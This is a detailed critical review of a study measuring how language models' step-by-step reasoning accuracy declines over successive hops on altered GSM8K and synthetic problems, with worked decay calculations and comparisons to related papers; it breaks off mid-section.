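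Coverage for the six models in the main test is between 96.7% and 98.9%, which suggests that they rarely left out a reference quantity. But the extractor also collects quantities stated in the problem, such as the price of a craft, which a solver is unlikely to miss. Hillary's problem states four of these. Counting them raises the alternative solution's coverage from 67%, for derived values alone, to 6/7, or 86%.

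A model can have high coverage and still get values wrong. If it wrote $96 instead of $95, it would have full coverage but fail the check for that value. When coverage is low, a poor consistency score may come partly from a different solution method.

Other researchers have had the same problem with single references. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which tests models on science and mathematics problems that include images, supplies several reference solutions where possible, and a model scores well if its solution is close to any one of them. This reduces the bias, but someone must think of the alternative solutions in advance.

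A grader can also judge each step on its own logic, without reference steps. In one problem from the geometry set *GeoLaux* (2025), the reference solution draws extra lines on the figure, but OpenAI's o3 used coordinates. The grader, o4-mini, found no errors and gave the solution full marks. A comparison with the reference steps would have penalized it heavily. However, the score then depends on the grading model's mathematical judgment, whereas the extractor in Pandey and colleagues' method only has to find and copy numbers.

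### Decay

Pandey and colleagues summarize each model with two numbers. The base is its score at the first hop, and the decay is how steeply the score falls after that. They calculate the decay by using least squares to fit a straight line to the scores and reversing the sign of its slope. An ideal reasoner would score 1 at every hop, so its base would be 1 and its decay 0.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the scores at hops 1 to 5 are 0.890, 0.827, 0.791, 0.767 and 0.708. The calculation multiplies each score by its distance from the middle hop.

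| Hop | Score | Distance from hop 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.890 | −2 | −1.780 |
| 2 | 0.827 | −1 | −0.827 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.767 | 1 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.708 | 2 | 1.416 |

The products add up to −0.424. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10) gives a slope of −0.0424, so the line falls by about 4.2 percentage points per hop. Pandey and colleagues then rescale the hops, which turns the slope per hop into a slope over the whole range. Multiplying by 5 and reversing the sign gives 0.212, which matches the decay they report.

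The printed formula gives a slightly different decay, 0.170, because it numbers the hops from 0 to 4 and divides each by 4, which multiplies the slope per hop by 4. The published figure of 0.212 comes from numbering the hops from 1 to 5 and dividing each by 5. The choice doesn't affect a comparison of models over the same five hops, but it changes what the number means. The model lost 18 points between the first hop and the fifth, not the 21 that a decay of 0.212 might suggest, because there are only four intervals between five hops.

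The scale matters more in comparisons between the two tests. Llama-3.3-70B has a reported decay of 0.0212 on the artificial problems, a tenth of its figure for the school problems. Yet its score falls more on the artificial problems, from 0.85 at the first hop to 0.61 at the twelfth. The figure of 0.0212 seems to be roughly the fall in score per hop, since a line through the 12 published scores falls by 0.026 per hop. The decay figures from the two tests should not be compared directly.

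Decay is also hard to interpret without the base, since a model that was wrong every time would have a decay of zero. On the artificial problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a reported decay of 0.0211, almost the same as Llama-3.3-70B's. But its base is only 0.21, compared with 0.85 for the Llama model, and by the twelfth hop it gets nothing right. Its line is fairly flat because it had little accuracy to lose.

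### Checking values and checking inferences

The model-train problem, in which Llama-3-8B doubled 1,136 incorrectly, shows how checking values differs from checking inferences. Max receives 53 trains every birthday and 18 every Christmas for 16 years, and his parents then give him double the number he already has. The table applies both checks to the model's solution. The value check compares each number with the reference, while the inference check accepts a number if it follows from the problem and the model's own earlier numbers.

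| Quantity | Correct value | Model's value | Value check | Inference check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday trains (53 × 16) | 848 | 848 | Pass | Pass |
| Christmas trains (18 × 16) | 288 | 288 | Pass | Pass |
| Trains received so far | 1,136 | 1,136 | Pass | Pass |
| Parents' gift | 2,272 | 2,268 | Fail | Fail |
| Final total | 3,408 | 3,404 | Fail | Pass |

The model passes the value check at hops 1 to 3 and fails it at hops 4 and 5, although its last addition was correct. Any further steps that depended on the gift would almost certainly have had wrong values too. Scores can therefore fall at later hops even if a model is equally reliable at every step.

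Pandey and colleagues' first definition, with a complete proof system, would accept the last step, but their practical definition rejects it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids choosing between these definitions by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. This gives cleaner labels but removes any evidence of how the model reasons after its first error.

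The prefix partly resolves this ambiguity. If the tester supplies the first four values, including the correct 2,272, the model only has to add 1,136 and 2,272. It has no earlier error to carry forward, so a wrong value at this first hop is good evidence of a faulty step or a misread problem. A wrong value at a later hop could still result from an error at an earlier one.

Pandey and colleagues' main text defines a hop as a link in a graph that shows which values depend on which, but their appendix numbers hops by the order in which quantities appear in the reference solution. The number of Christmas trains comes second in that order, so without a prefix it counts as two hops away. But its calculation, 18 × 16, does not depend on the number of birthday trains, so a solver could do it first. For this problem, the final total is five hops away by order but only four by the longest chain of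 dependent calculations. The score at a given hop is therefore an average over inferences of somewhat different depths.

The score also depends on how closely the values have to match. For the artificial problems, Pandey and colleagues accept an answer within 5% of the correct one. They do not mention this tolerance for the school problems, where it would be far too loose. The model's 2,268 is within 0.2% of the correct 2,272, so both of its wrong values would count as correct.

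A value check can also miss an invalid step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example from a set of artificial grade-school problems with deliberately odd quantities. The problem states that the number of "Stork's Thalamus" is 7 more than the number of "Owl's Organs", but the model added 7 to "Owl's Cells" instead. Both quantities were 0, so the model still got the correct value, 7, and every later value was also correct. A checker that compared the step with the wording of the problem marked it as invalid, but a comparison of values would find nothing wrong at any hop. It would reveal the mistake only in a version of the problem where the two quantities were different.

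## The test on altered grade-school problems

In one GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624. Pandey and colleagues print an altered version in which he sends a 36-page letter to each of 71 friends 32 times a week. The method is the same, but the answer is 4,253,184.

### How the pipeline alters a problem

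Each model first solves the original problem step by step. Llama-3-70B, an older Meta model that was not being tested, then replaces the numbers in the question and solution with named placeholders. For James's problem, the template would read something like "James writes a {pages}-page letter to {friends} different friends {times} times a week." Llama-3-70B also records each placeholder's meaning and original value.

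Next, Llama-3-70B writes a Python program to solve the problem. For James, the program needs only three lines:

```
pages_per_round = pages * friends
pages_per_week = pages_per_round * times
pages_per_year = pages_per_week * 52
```

The test compares each model's solution with a template taken from that model's own earlier solution. This probably explains much of the high coverage, because a model is likely to solve the same kind of problem the same way twice. It also means that hops may differ in size between models. If one model writes a calculation as two steps and another combines them into one, the same quantity can be at hop 3 for the first model and hop 2 for the second.

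A problem stays in the test only if it passes several checks. The template must have the right format, and the program must run and include every listed quantity. The program must also reproduce the values in the model's solution when run with the original numbers, and the model's final answer must match the GSM8K answer key.

These checks use only one set of numbers, so they can miss a wrong formula. James writes to 2 friends twice a week, and because 2 × 2 equals 2 + 2, a program that calculated his weekly pages as 3 × (2 + 2) would get the correct 12 and pass. With the new numbers, it would give 36 × (71 + 32) = 3,708 instead of 81,792, and the test would mark correct solutions as wrong. Llama-3-70B is unlikely to make this mistake, but a second set of numbers with a known answer would have caught it.

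A sampler then draws new numbers, replacing whole numbers with whole numbers and decimals with decimals. The program calculates the new intermediate values and the new answer. If any calculated value is not positive, the sampler tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. It makes ten altered versions of each problem.

| Quantity | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the letter | 3 | 36 |
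| Friends | 2 | 71 |
| Times a week | 2 | 32 |
| Pages each time he writes | 6 | 2,556 |
| Pages a week | 12 | 81,792 |
| Pages a year | 624 | 4,253,184 |

To supply a prefix, the tester fills in the first steps of the template solution and places them at the start of the model's reply. The tester also removes the special marker that chat models use to end a reply, so the model continues from the supplied steps. With a one-step prefix, for example, the reply would start with the step that James writes 36 × 71 = 2,556 pages each time, and the model would have to multiply by 32 next.

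Finally, Llama-3-70B extracts the values from the model's text so that they can be compared with the program's values. Microsoft's Phi-4 got this version of James's problem wrong. It multiplied 36 by 71 and took the result, 2,556, as the total for a week, ignoring the 32. It then multiplied 2,556 by 52 and answered 132,912. Both multiplications are correct, but the weekly and yearly totals are wrong.

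### The 165 remaining problems

Pandey and colleagues started with 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. Llama-3-70B failed to produce a usable template about 30% of the time, and other checks removed more problems. A problem also had to pass for all six models, and only 165 did. These gave 1,650 altered problems before any prefixes were added.

The six models come from three companies:

- Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4, from Microsoft
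- Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, from Meta
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, from Alibaba

A problem is used only if it passes for every model in a comparison, so the choice of models affects the set of problems and therefore the scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a decay of 0.056 in the main test, but 0.061 and 0.119 in two smaller comparisons with other models. Its first-hop score also varies, from 84% to 88%. Because the decay can double when the problems change, it is too imprecise to support fine distinctions between models.

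### Scores from the first hop to the fifth

The table gives deductive consistency on the altered problems as a percentage, averaged over prefixes. The last two columns compare the fifth hop with the first.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Hop 5 | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 93.7 | 90.4 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 10.5 | 11% |
| Phi-4 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 13.0 | 15% |
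| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 82.7 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 18.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88.4 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 4.3 | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 85.6 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 19.5 | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 35% |

All six models do worse at the fifth hop than at the first, but the claimed fall of 15 to 30% fits only three of them, whether the fall is measured in percentage points or relative to the first hop. Both Qwen models fall by less than 15% on either measure.

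Qwen2.5-Math-7B's consistency may not fall at all. The standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary by chance, is 1.8 points at the first hop and 3.9 at the fifth. The 4.3-point difference between the two scores is about as large as its own standard error. At the fifth hop, this 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 72-billion-parameter version and well above Llama-3.3-70B, so size alone does not determine how quickly a model's consistency declines. Both Qwen models specialize in mathematics, which may have helped.

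Pandey and colleagues found that calculation errors spread through a solution. However, first-hop scores are high, so they rejected the main explanation being that unfamiliar problems cause early mistakes which then spread.

The reported score on the original problems was 100% at every hop, but on the altered problems the models had already lost between 6 and 24 points at the first hop. Llama-3.3-70B lost 11 points at the first hop and another 18 over the next four. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 12 points at the first hop, almost three times what it lost over the next four. Across the six models, the first-hop loss made up between 38% and 73% of the total loss at the fifth hop.

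The first hop is the step right after the prefix, so it can fall in the middle or at the end of a solution. A model can fail at it even when every earlier value is correct. Much of the error on altered problems comes from these single steps, which don't require reasoning over many hops.

### Longer prefixes

Deductive consistency barely changed with the number of steps in the prefix.

| Model | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | Prefix 3 | Prefix 4 | Prefix 5 |
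|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 88.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.5 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.8 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 76.6 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.8 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 66.4 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that consistency depends on the number of hops but not on the number of premises. The flat rows fit this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Longer prefixes leave fewer of the difficult distant hops (right censoring), so the averages should rise even if the extra premises make no difference, and flat scores could hide a small harmful effect. But only long problems have room for a long prefix, and long problems may be harder, which would lower the averages. The averages cannot separate these two biases. Comparing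 prefixes of different lengths at a single hop, using problems with the same number of steps, would be a better test.

The prefixes are also short, with at most seven steps, because GSM8K problems are so simple. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The result is weak evidence about whether a model can keep track of several pages of premises.

### Different wording

Another possible explanation was that a model reasons less well when its solution is in an unfamiliar style. To test this, Pandey and colleagues rewrote the supplied steps in three ways. In one example, Yasna has two books to read, one with 60 pages and one with 12. In the original step, she has 60 + 12 = 72 pages to read. The rewritten versions are an ordinary paraphrase, a formal rule with the expression ADD(60, 12), and a sentence that gives the total before the two numbers.

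The rewording lowered first-hop scores by at most 6 points. The differences were statistically significant, but Pandey and colleagues considered them too small to matter because the effect sizes were below 0.1. (An effect size of this kind expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation, and people usually call 0.2 small.)

Some of the differences are larger at later hops. Phi-3.5-mini's score at the third hop fell from 76% to 61% with the formal wording, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell from 85% to 73% with the reversed wording. The formal wording also raised the Qwen model's decay from 0.056 to 0.144. These models seem more sensitive to style than the overall effect size suggests. Still, style cannot explain the falls in the main results, because the supplied steps in that test kept the wording of each model's own solution.

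### Comparing models with different training

Pandey and colleagues also compared related models on the altered problems to see whether further training helps. The mathematical Qwen models, which had undergone reinforcement learning, had lower decay than Alibaba's general-purpose models of the same size. Decay was 0.173 for the 72-billion-parameter mathematical model and 0.234 for its general-purpose counterpart, and 0.119 and 0.162 for the smaller pair. But the smaller mathematical model had a lower first-hop score than its counterpart, 84% compared with 89%.

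The paper attributes the lower decay to reinforcement learning, but the models specialized for mathematics were also trained on much more mathematical text. The comparison therefore does not show which type of training lowered the decay.

Two other models were trained on worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Both had higher decay than their comparison models. The difference was large for the version based on a small Qwen model (0.196, versus 0.061 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and smaller for the one based on Llama-3.3-70B (0.249, versus 0.201).

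The prefixes may have put these two models at a disadvantage. The models normally do a lot of exploratory working before they write a solution, and a prefix that starts with the finished solution may reduce this. Testing them without any prefix, or with the same correct steps included in the question, would be useful.

### What GPT-4o counted as mistakes

To find out what went wrong, Pandey and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the errors in the models' solutions. It used three categories:

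- **Calculation errors** include arithmetic mistakes, rounding errors and propagated errors.
- **Understanding errors** are wrong assumptions or contradictions of a stated fact.
- **Logical errors** are wrong uses of a rule or formula.

The researchers divided the original problems into five groups for each model, based on how many altered versions the model answered correctly. The table shows the error rates for the group where a model got some versions right, but no more than 40%. The rates in a row can add up to more than 1 because one solution can contain several errors.

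| Model | Calculation | Understanding | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Pandey and colleagues report that calculation errors were the most common, which is true in 20 of the 30 combinations of model and group. Understanding errors were more common in the other ten, eight of which involve Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-Math-72B. These two models had the highest first-hop scores, so misreading the problem seems to cause a larger share of errors in stronger models. Logical errors were the least common in all 30 combinations.

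The calculation category is too broad to be a good measure of arithmetic, because a single misreading can also be counted as a calculation error. In the letter problem, Phi-4's only mistake was to ignore the 32. It multiplied correctly, but GPT-4o recorded a calculation error as well as a wrong assumption.

GPT-4o also reported many errors in the group where the models had answered every version correctly. For Llama-3-8B, the reported rate of calculation errors in this group was 0.61. Some of these may be harmless rounding errors or real mistakes that did not affect the answer, but GPT-4o may also have reported errors that weren't there. Without a human check, the labels are a rough guide at best.

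### Problems that the new numbers broke

Some altered problems are impossible. In one, two vampires arrive in a village of 33 people, and each vampire turns 95 more people into vampires every night. The task is to find the number of vampires after two nights. Qwen2.5-Math-72B followed the rule and calculated 192 vampires after the first night and 18,432 after the second.

GPT-4o recorded a logical error because a village of 33 people cannot produce 18,432 vampires. But the sampler created that contradiction, and the model applied the stated rule correctly. A reference program that applied the same rule would also give 18,432, so the solution would get full marks for deductive consistency. The model could still have pointed out the contradiction, as a careful student might have.

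The rule that every value must be positive does not prevent this, and it does not always prevent simpler contradictions either. In one GSM8K problem, a truck contains 26 pink hard hats, of which Carl takes 4 and John takes 6. Pandey and colleagues use an altered version as an example for the extractor. In that version, Carl takes 10 pink hats and John takes another 7, although the truck contains only 5.

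The printed solution subtracts every removal from the total number of hats, so its values are 36, 26, 19 and 5. These are all positive, so nothing seems wrong. GSM8K's own solution counts the pink hats separately, so it would reach −5 when it subtracted the hats Carl takes. Whether the check catches an impossible problem can therefore depend on how the model solved the original.

Other supposed errors are disagreements about what a sentence means. Pandey and colleagues argue that "My brother is twice more older than me" means the brother is three times the speaker's age, and they count it as a mistake when a model takes it to mean twice the speaker's age. Many people would read the sentence the way the models did.

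The paper also mentions problems in which a week has 97 days. An ideal deductive reasoner should accept that premise and calculate with it, so these problems are fair tests of deduction if the premise is clearly stated. They are less useful for testing whether a model can solve new school problems, since no teacher would set them. It would help to know how many of the 1,650 altered problems are impossible or strange, and what the scores are without them.

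### Does memorization explain the gap?

Pandey and colleagues argue that the models' decline over several hops was "masked by memorization" on the original problems. Their main evidence is that scores were 100% at every hop on the originals but lower on the altered versions. Memorization is plausible, since there is evidence that some other small models were trained on parts of GSM8K. But the difference in scores has at least two other possible causes.

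The way the problems were chosen raises the scores on the originals. A problem stayed in the test only if every model had answered the original correctly and the program had reproduced the values in its solution. If the scores on the originals come from these same solutions, they must be 100%. If the models solved the originals again, the scores would still be unusually high, because the checks had already removed the failures.

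Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves every problem correctly 90% of the time. A tester gives it 1,000 problems and keeps the 900 it gets right, so its score on those is 100%. The tester then gives it altered versions that are exactly as hard, and it gets 90% of them right. Its score has fallen by 10 points, although it is equally good at both sets of problems.

This selection effect is limited because the problems a model has already solved once are, on average, easier for it. On a second attempt, it should do at least as well on them as it does on GSM8K as a whole. For a model that normally gets 95% of GSM8K answers right, selection could therefore explain at most about 5 points of a drop in final-answer accuracy. The stronger models do well on GSM8K, so selection probably explains only a small part of their drop in accuracy.

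The other possible cause is that the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. The original letter problem requires 3 × 2, 6 × 2 and 12 × 52, while the altered one requires 36 × 71, 2,556 × 32 and 81,792 × 52. Many people could do the original in their heads but would need paper for the altered version. A model that had never seen either problem would probably also do better on the original.

Larger numbers can affect a model's logic as well as its arithmetic. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a February 2025 paper (not the survey with the same main title), enlarged the numbers in GSM8K problems and kept everything else the same. Logical errors became more common as the numbers grew in all the models except GPT-4o. Most of the increase came with the first few enlargements. The paper suggests that models mostly learn from problems with small numbers, so problems with large ones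 are unfamiliar. This kind of dependence on training data is different from remembering the answer to a particular problem.

Pandey and colleagues could reasonably reply that selecting problems a model has solved is useful, because a failure on an altered version is more informative when the model has shown it can find a suitable method. They could add that the fall from the first hop to the fifth occurs within the altered problems, so it does not depend on the comparison with the originals.

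The second reply is stronger, but number size could also contribute to the fall in scores across hops. In the letter problem, each result is larger than the one before. The fifth hop is always at least five steps into a solution, where the numbers are often larger, while the first hop includes early steps. To separate distance from size, a tester could compare scores for the same value with different prefixes. James's yearly total requires 81,792 × 52 whether the model starts from scratch or receives the first two steps. If the model does worse from scratch, the difficulty of that multiplication cannot be the reason.

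A test of memorization would need three versions of each problem: the original, one with new numbers of about the same size, and one with larger numbers. The models would solve all three from scratch, and the tester would keep every result. Lower scores on the version with similar numbers than on the original would be good evidence that the models depended on the familiar version. A further drop with larger numbers would show the effect of size. The tester would also have to remove impossible problems and keep the arithmetic similar at every step, since changing 20 × 5 to 27 × 8 makes the calculation harder without adding a digit.

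Because the published comparison combines these effects, it shows that the models are less reliable on the altered problems but not how much of the difference comes from memory.

### What the later version adds

The abstract of the version presented at the ICML 2025 machine-learning conference is more cautious about memorization, saying only that existing benchmarks "may be memorized". It also no longer calls the decline over several hops a "fundamental limitation".

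Pandey and colleagues now include ProntoQA, a set of logic questions generated by a program. A question might state that every wumpus is a tumpus, that every tumpus is bright, and that Max is a wumpus, and ask whether Max is bright. The solver has to apply the same rule of deduction repeatedly, and a program can check each step. On ProntoQA, as on GSM8K, consistency did not change with the length of the prefix, and the number of steps the model had to write was the main source of error.

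The ProntoQA result is the best answer to the objection about number size. ProntoQA questions contain no arithmetic, so large numbers cannot explain the errors. The result supports the claim that longer reasoning chains themselves cause errors, but it does not show that memorization hid this effect on GSM8K.

In the later version, Pandey and colleagues also tested possible remedies. They found that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and external tools reduced some kinds of error but did not completely remove the decay. If a tool did all the arithmetic, any remaining decay would have to come from other mistakes, such as misreading the problem or choosing the wrong operation. Large numbers could still contribute, since they also seem to make those mistakes more likely.

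## Why accuracy falls as the chain of steps grows

On altered school problems, models did worse five hops after a prefix than one hop after it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Every step carries the same small risk of error, and the risks add up.
- Later steps are riskier than earlier ones, even when everything so far is correct.
- An error in the text makes new errors more likely, even in steps that don't depend on it.
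- The model has trouble finding the premises it needs, and longer problems give it more to search through.

These explanations can all be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the error rate is constant, each step has to become more accurate. If errors lead to more errors, removing the mistakes from the text might help.

### A constant error rate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error. It then gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect run falls to some level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives:

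t = ln s ÷ ln p

For s = 50%, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy per step | Step at which a perfect run becomes less than 50% likely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step test, but it makes the model's longest reliable task ten times longer.

Llama-3.3-70B's scores on the altered GSM8K problems fit a decline by a constant proportion at each hop. The model got 89% of first-hop values and 71% of fifth-hop values right, which matches keeping 94.5% of its score at each hop after the first (0.89 × 0.945⁴ ≈ 0.71).

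| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Hop 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 89.0% | 82.7% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Keeping 94.5% per hop after the first | 89.0% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 71.0% |
| Keeping 89% at every hop | 89.0% | 79.2% | 70.5% | 62.7% | 55.8% |

Each value in the second row is within one standard error of the actual score at that hop. But a straight line fits about as well, so five scores are not enough to confirm the formula.

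The third row shows the accuracy each model would have if every step were as likely to go wrong as the first. All six models did better than this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the widest margin, scoring 84% at the fifth hop, compared with the 54% predicted from its first-hop score.

There are two likely reasons. Some altered problems are hard from the start, perhaps because the numbers are large or the wording is ambiguous, so a model that fails on them does so at the first hop, and later hops can't lower its accuracy on them any further. Also, consecutive values don't always depend on each other, as with the birthday and Christmas trains.

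Pandey and colleagues write in their abstract that the natural propagation of early errors does not explain the trend, because first-hop scores are high. High first-hop scores are a good argument against the idea that unfamiliar numbers cause mistakes at the start, but errors can still compound after a good start. A model that gets 89% of first steps right and then loses 5.5% of its score at each hop will be at 71% after four more hops.

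Propagation probably explains much of the decline, since a value check marks most of the values that depend on an error as wrong.

The paper only reports averages over prefixes or over hops. First-hop scores for each prefix length would help to show whether late steps are riskier than early ones, because a score that stayed flat as the prefix grew would suggest that they are not.

### Artificial problems with up to 12 hops

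To study longer chains, Pandey and colleagues generated a set of artificial problems called SynDeduct. A program creates a network of quantities, gives some of them values, and defines each of the others as the sum or difference of two earlier ones. The quantities are named with random nouns.

The example in the paper has 60 quantities. Three have given values: Masako is 8, Nalca is 2 and Gassman is 5. The task is to find the value of Arvelo, which takes six steps:

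1. Certain = Nalca + Masako = 10
2. Irtysh = Certain + Gassman = 15
3. Horstman = Masako − Certain = −2
4. Pellicano = Horstman − Gassman = −7
5. SEPA = Certain + Irtysh = 25
6. Arvelo = Pellicano − SEPA = −32

The other 51 definitions are irrelevant. Pandey and colleagues included them to test whether a model can pick out the information it needs.

The tested model received the first step as a prefix and correctly calculated Irtysh, Horstman and Pellicano. It then calculated two quantities it didn't need and got stuck on a third, Nourse. It gave Nourse several wrong values and repeatedly wrote that Nalca was 10. Eventually it returned to the relevant quantities and correctly calculated that Arvelo was −32.

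The instruction to "calculate the value of each derived node" may have encouraged this detour. A model that followed it literally would do 57 calculations for a six-step problem.

For the longest problems, the tester takes a 24-step solution, supplies the first 12 steps and asks the model to complete the rest. The table shows percentage scores at selected hops, averaged over prefixes, and for the shortest and longest prefixes, averaged over hops.

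| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 3 | Hop 6 | Hop 9 | Hop 12 | Prefix 1 | Prefix 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.7 | 76.8 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 73.9 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 59.6 | 33.3 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.7 | 48.3 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 4.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.7 | 44.3 | 33.8 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 79.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 14.8 | 5.0 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
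| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.2 | 33.1 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 45.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.9 | 18.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 30.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.8 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.2 |

Every model did worse at later hops, as on GSM8K. But two results are different.

Longer prefixes lowered the accuracy of most models on SynDeduct but made almost no difference on GSM8K. As the SynDeduct prefix grew from 1 step to 12, six of the eight models lost between 15 and 59 points. Only the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models largely kept their accuracy.

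Right censoring cannot explain these losses, because every prefix length has the same mix of hops. The robustness found on GSM8K may apply only to short prefixes.

According to the abstract, predicting over many hops was still the main source of error on SynDeduct. Most of the models did lose more points from added hops than from longer prefixes. The clearest exception is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which lost 31 points between the first hop and the twelfth but 59 between the shortest prefix and the longest.

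The second difference is that some scores are already low at the first hop. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 88% of first-hop values right on GSM8K but only 21% on SynDeduct, where the arithmetic is just one addition or subtraction. The irrelevant definitions and the unfamiliar format are more likely causes than the calculation.

There is also some evidence that the error rate per hop rises as the chain grows. Qwen2.5-72B kept about 83% of its score per hop up to the ninth hop, but only 64% per hop over the last three. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the figure dropped from 97% to 82%. However, Pandey and colleagues warn that long problems can approach a model's limit on text length, and a solution that is cut off would count as wrong.

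### What further training changed

Pandey and colleagues also used SynDeduct to compare training methods. They conclude that reinforcement learning reduces decay, while training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 lowers consistency and increases decay.

The published decay figures seem to be on a different scale from those for GSM8K, and they can make a weak model look steady. It is fairer to compare how much of the first-hop score remains at later hops, as a share of that score.

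| Model | Published decay | Share left at hop 6 | Share left at hop 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.060 | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.027 | 60% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.043 | 45% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.021 | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.038 | 42% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.021 | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.031 | 88% | 45% |

The large mathematical Qwen model held up better than its general-purpose counterpart. The published decay is misleading for the small pair because it is half as large for the mathematical model, even though that model lost a greater share of its score.

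The conclusion about worked solutions is also only partly right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had much higher consistency than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the first hop (54% compared with 21%). The Llama version did start lower than Llama-3.3-70B (74% compared with 85%), but it kept a larger share of its score until the tenth hop and fell behind only after that.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that further training strengthens patterns for particular tasks more than it improves deduction in general. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was nearly as good as its general-purpose counterpart at the first hop on GSM8K, but scored less than half as much on SynDeduct.

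### Errors that lead to more errors

A word problem requires reading and planning as well as calculation. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and had to reply with the new total without writing any working.

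A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The score therefore measures inference at each turn, and errors carried over from earlier turns do not lower it.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect start.

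To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone accounts for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies increased.

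Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. Errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

Self-conditioning could contribute to the results on GSM8K. The prefix is always correct, so it should not trigger errors at any length, but a model's own mistakes could trigger more at later hops. Ordinary compounding of errors would produce the same pattern, and checking values cannot distinguish the two.

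The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used "thinking", which means writing out long working before each reply. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even if every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at a task instead of continuing the text. It may also be because the working from earlier turns is deleted, so the model reasons through each turn without seeing it.

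### Recovering from a mistake

The formula pᵗ assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model does recover. For each of 100 MATH problems, they had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with one subtle mistake, then put that step at the start of the answer from Qwen3-4B, a small model. The step is like a DeduCE prefix, except that it is wrong.

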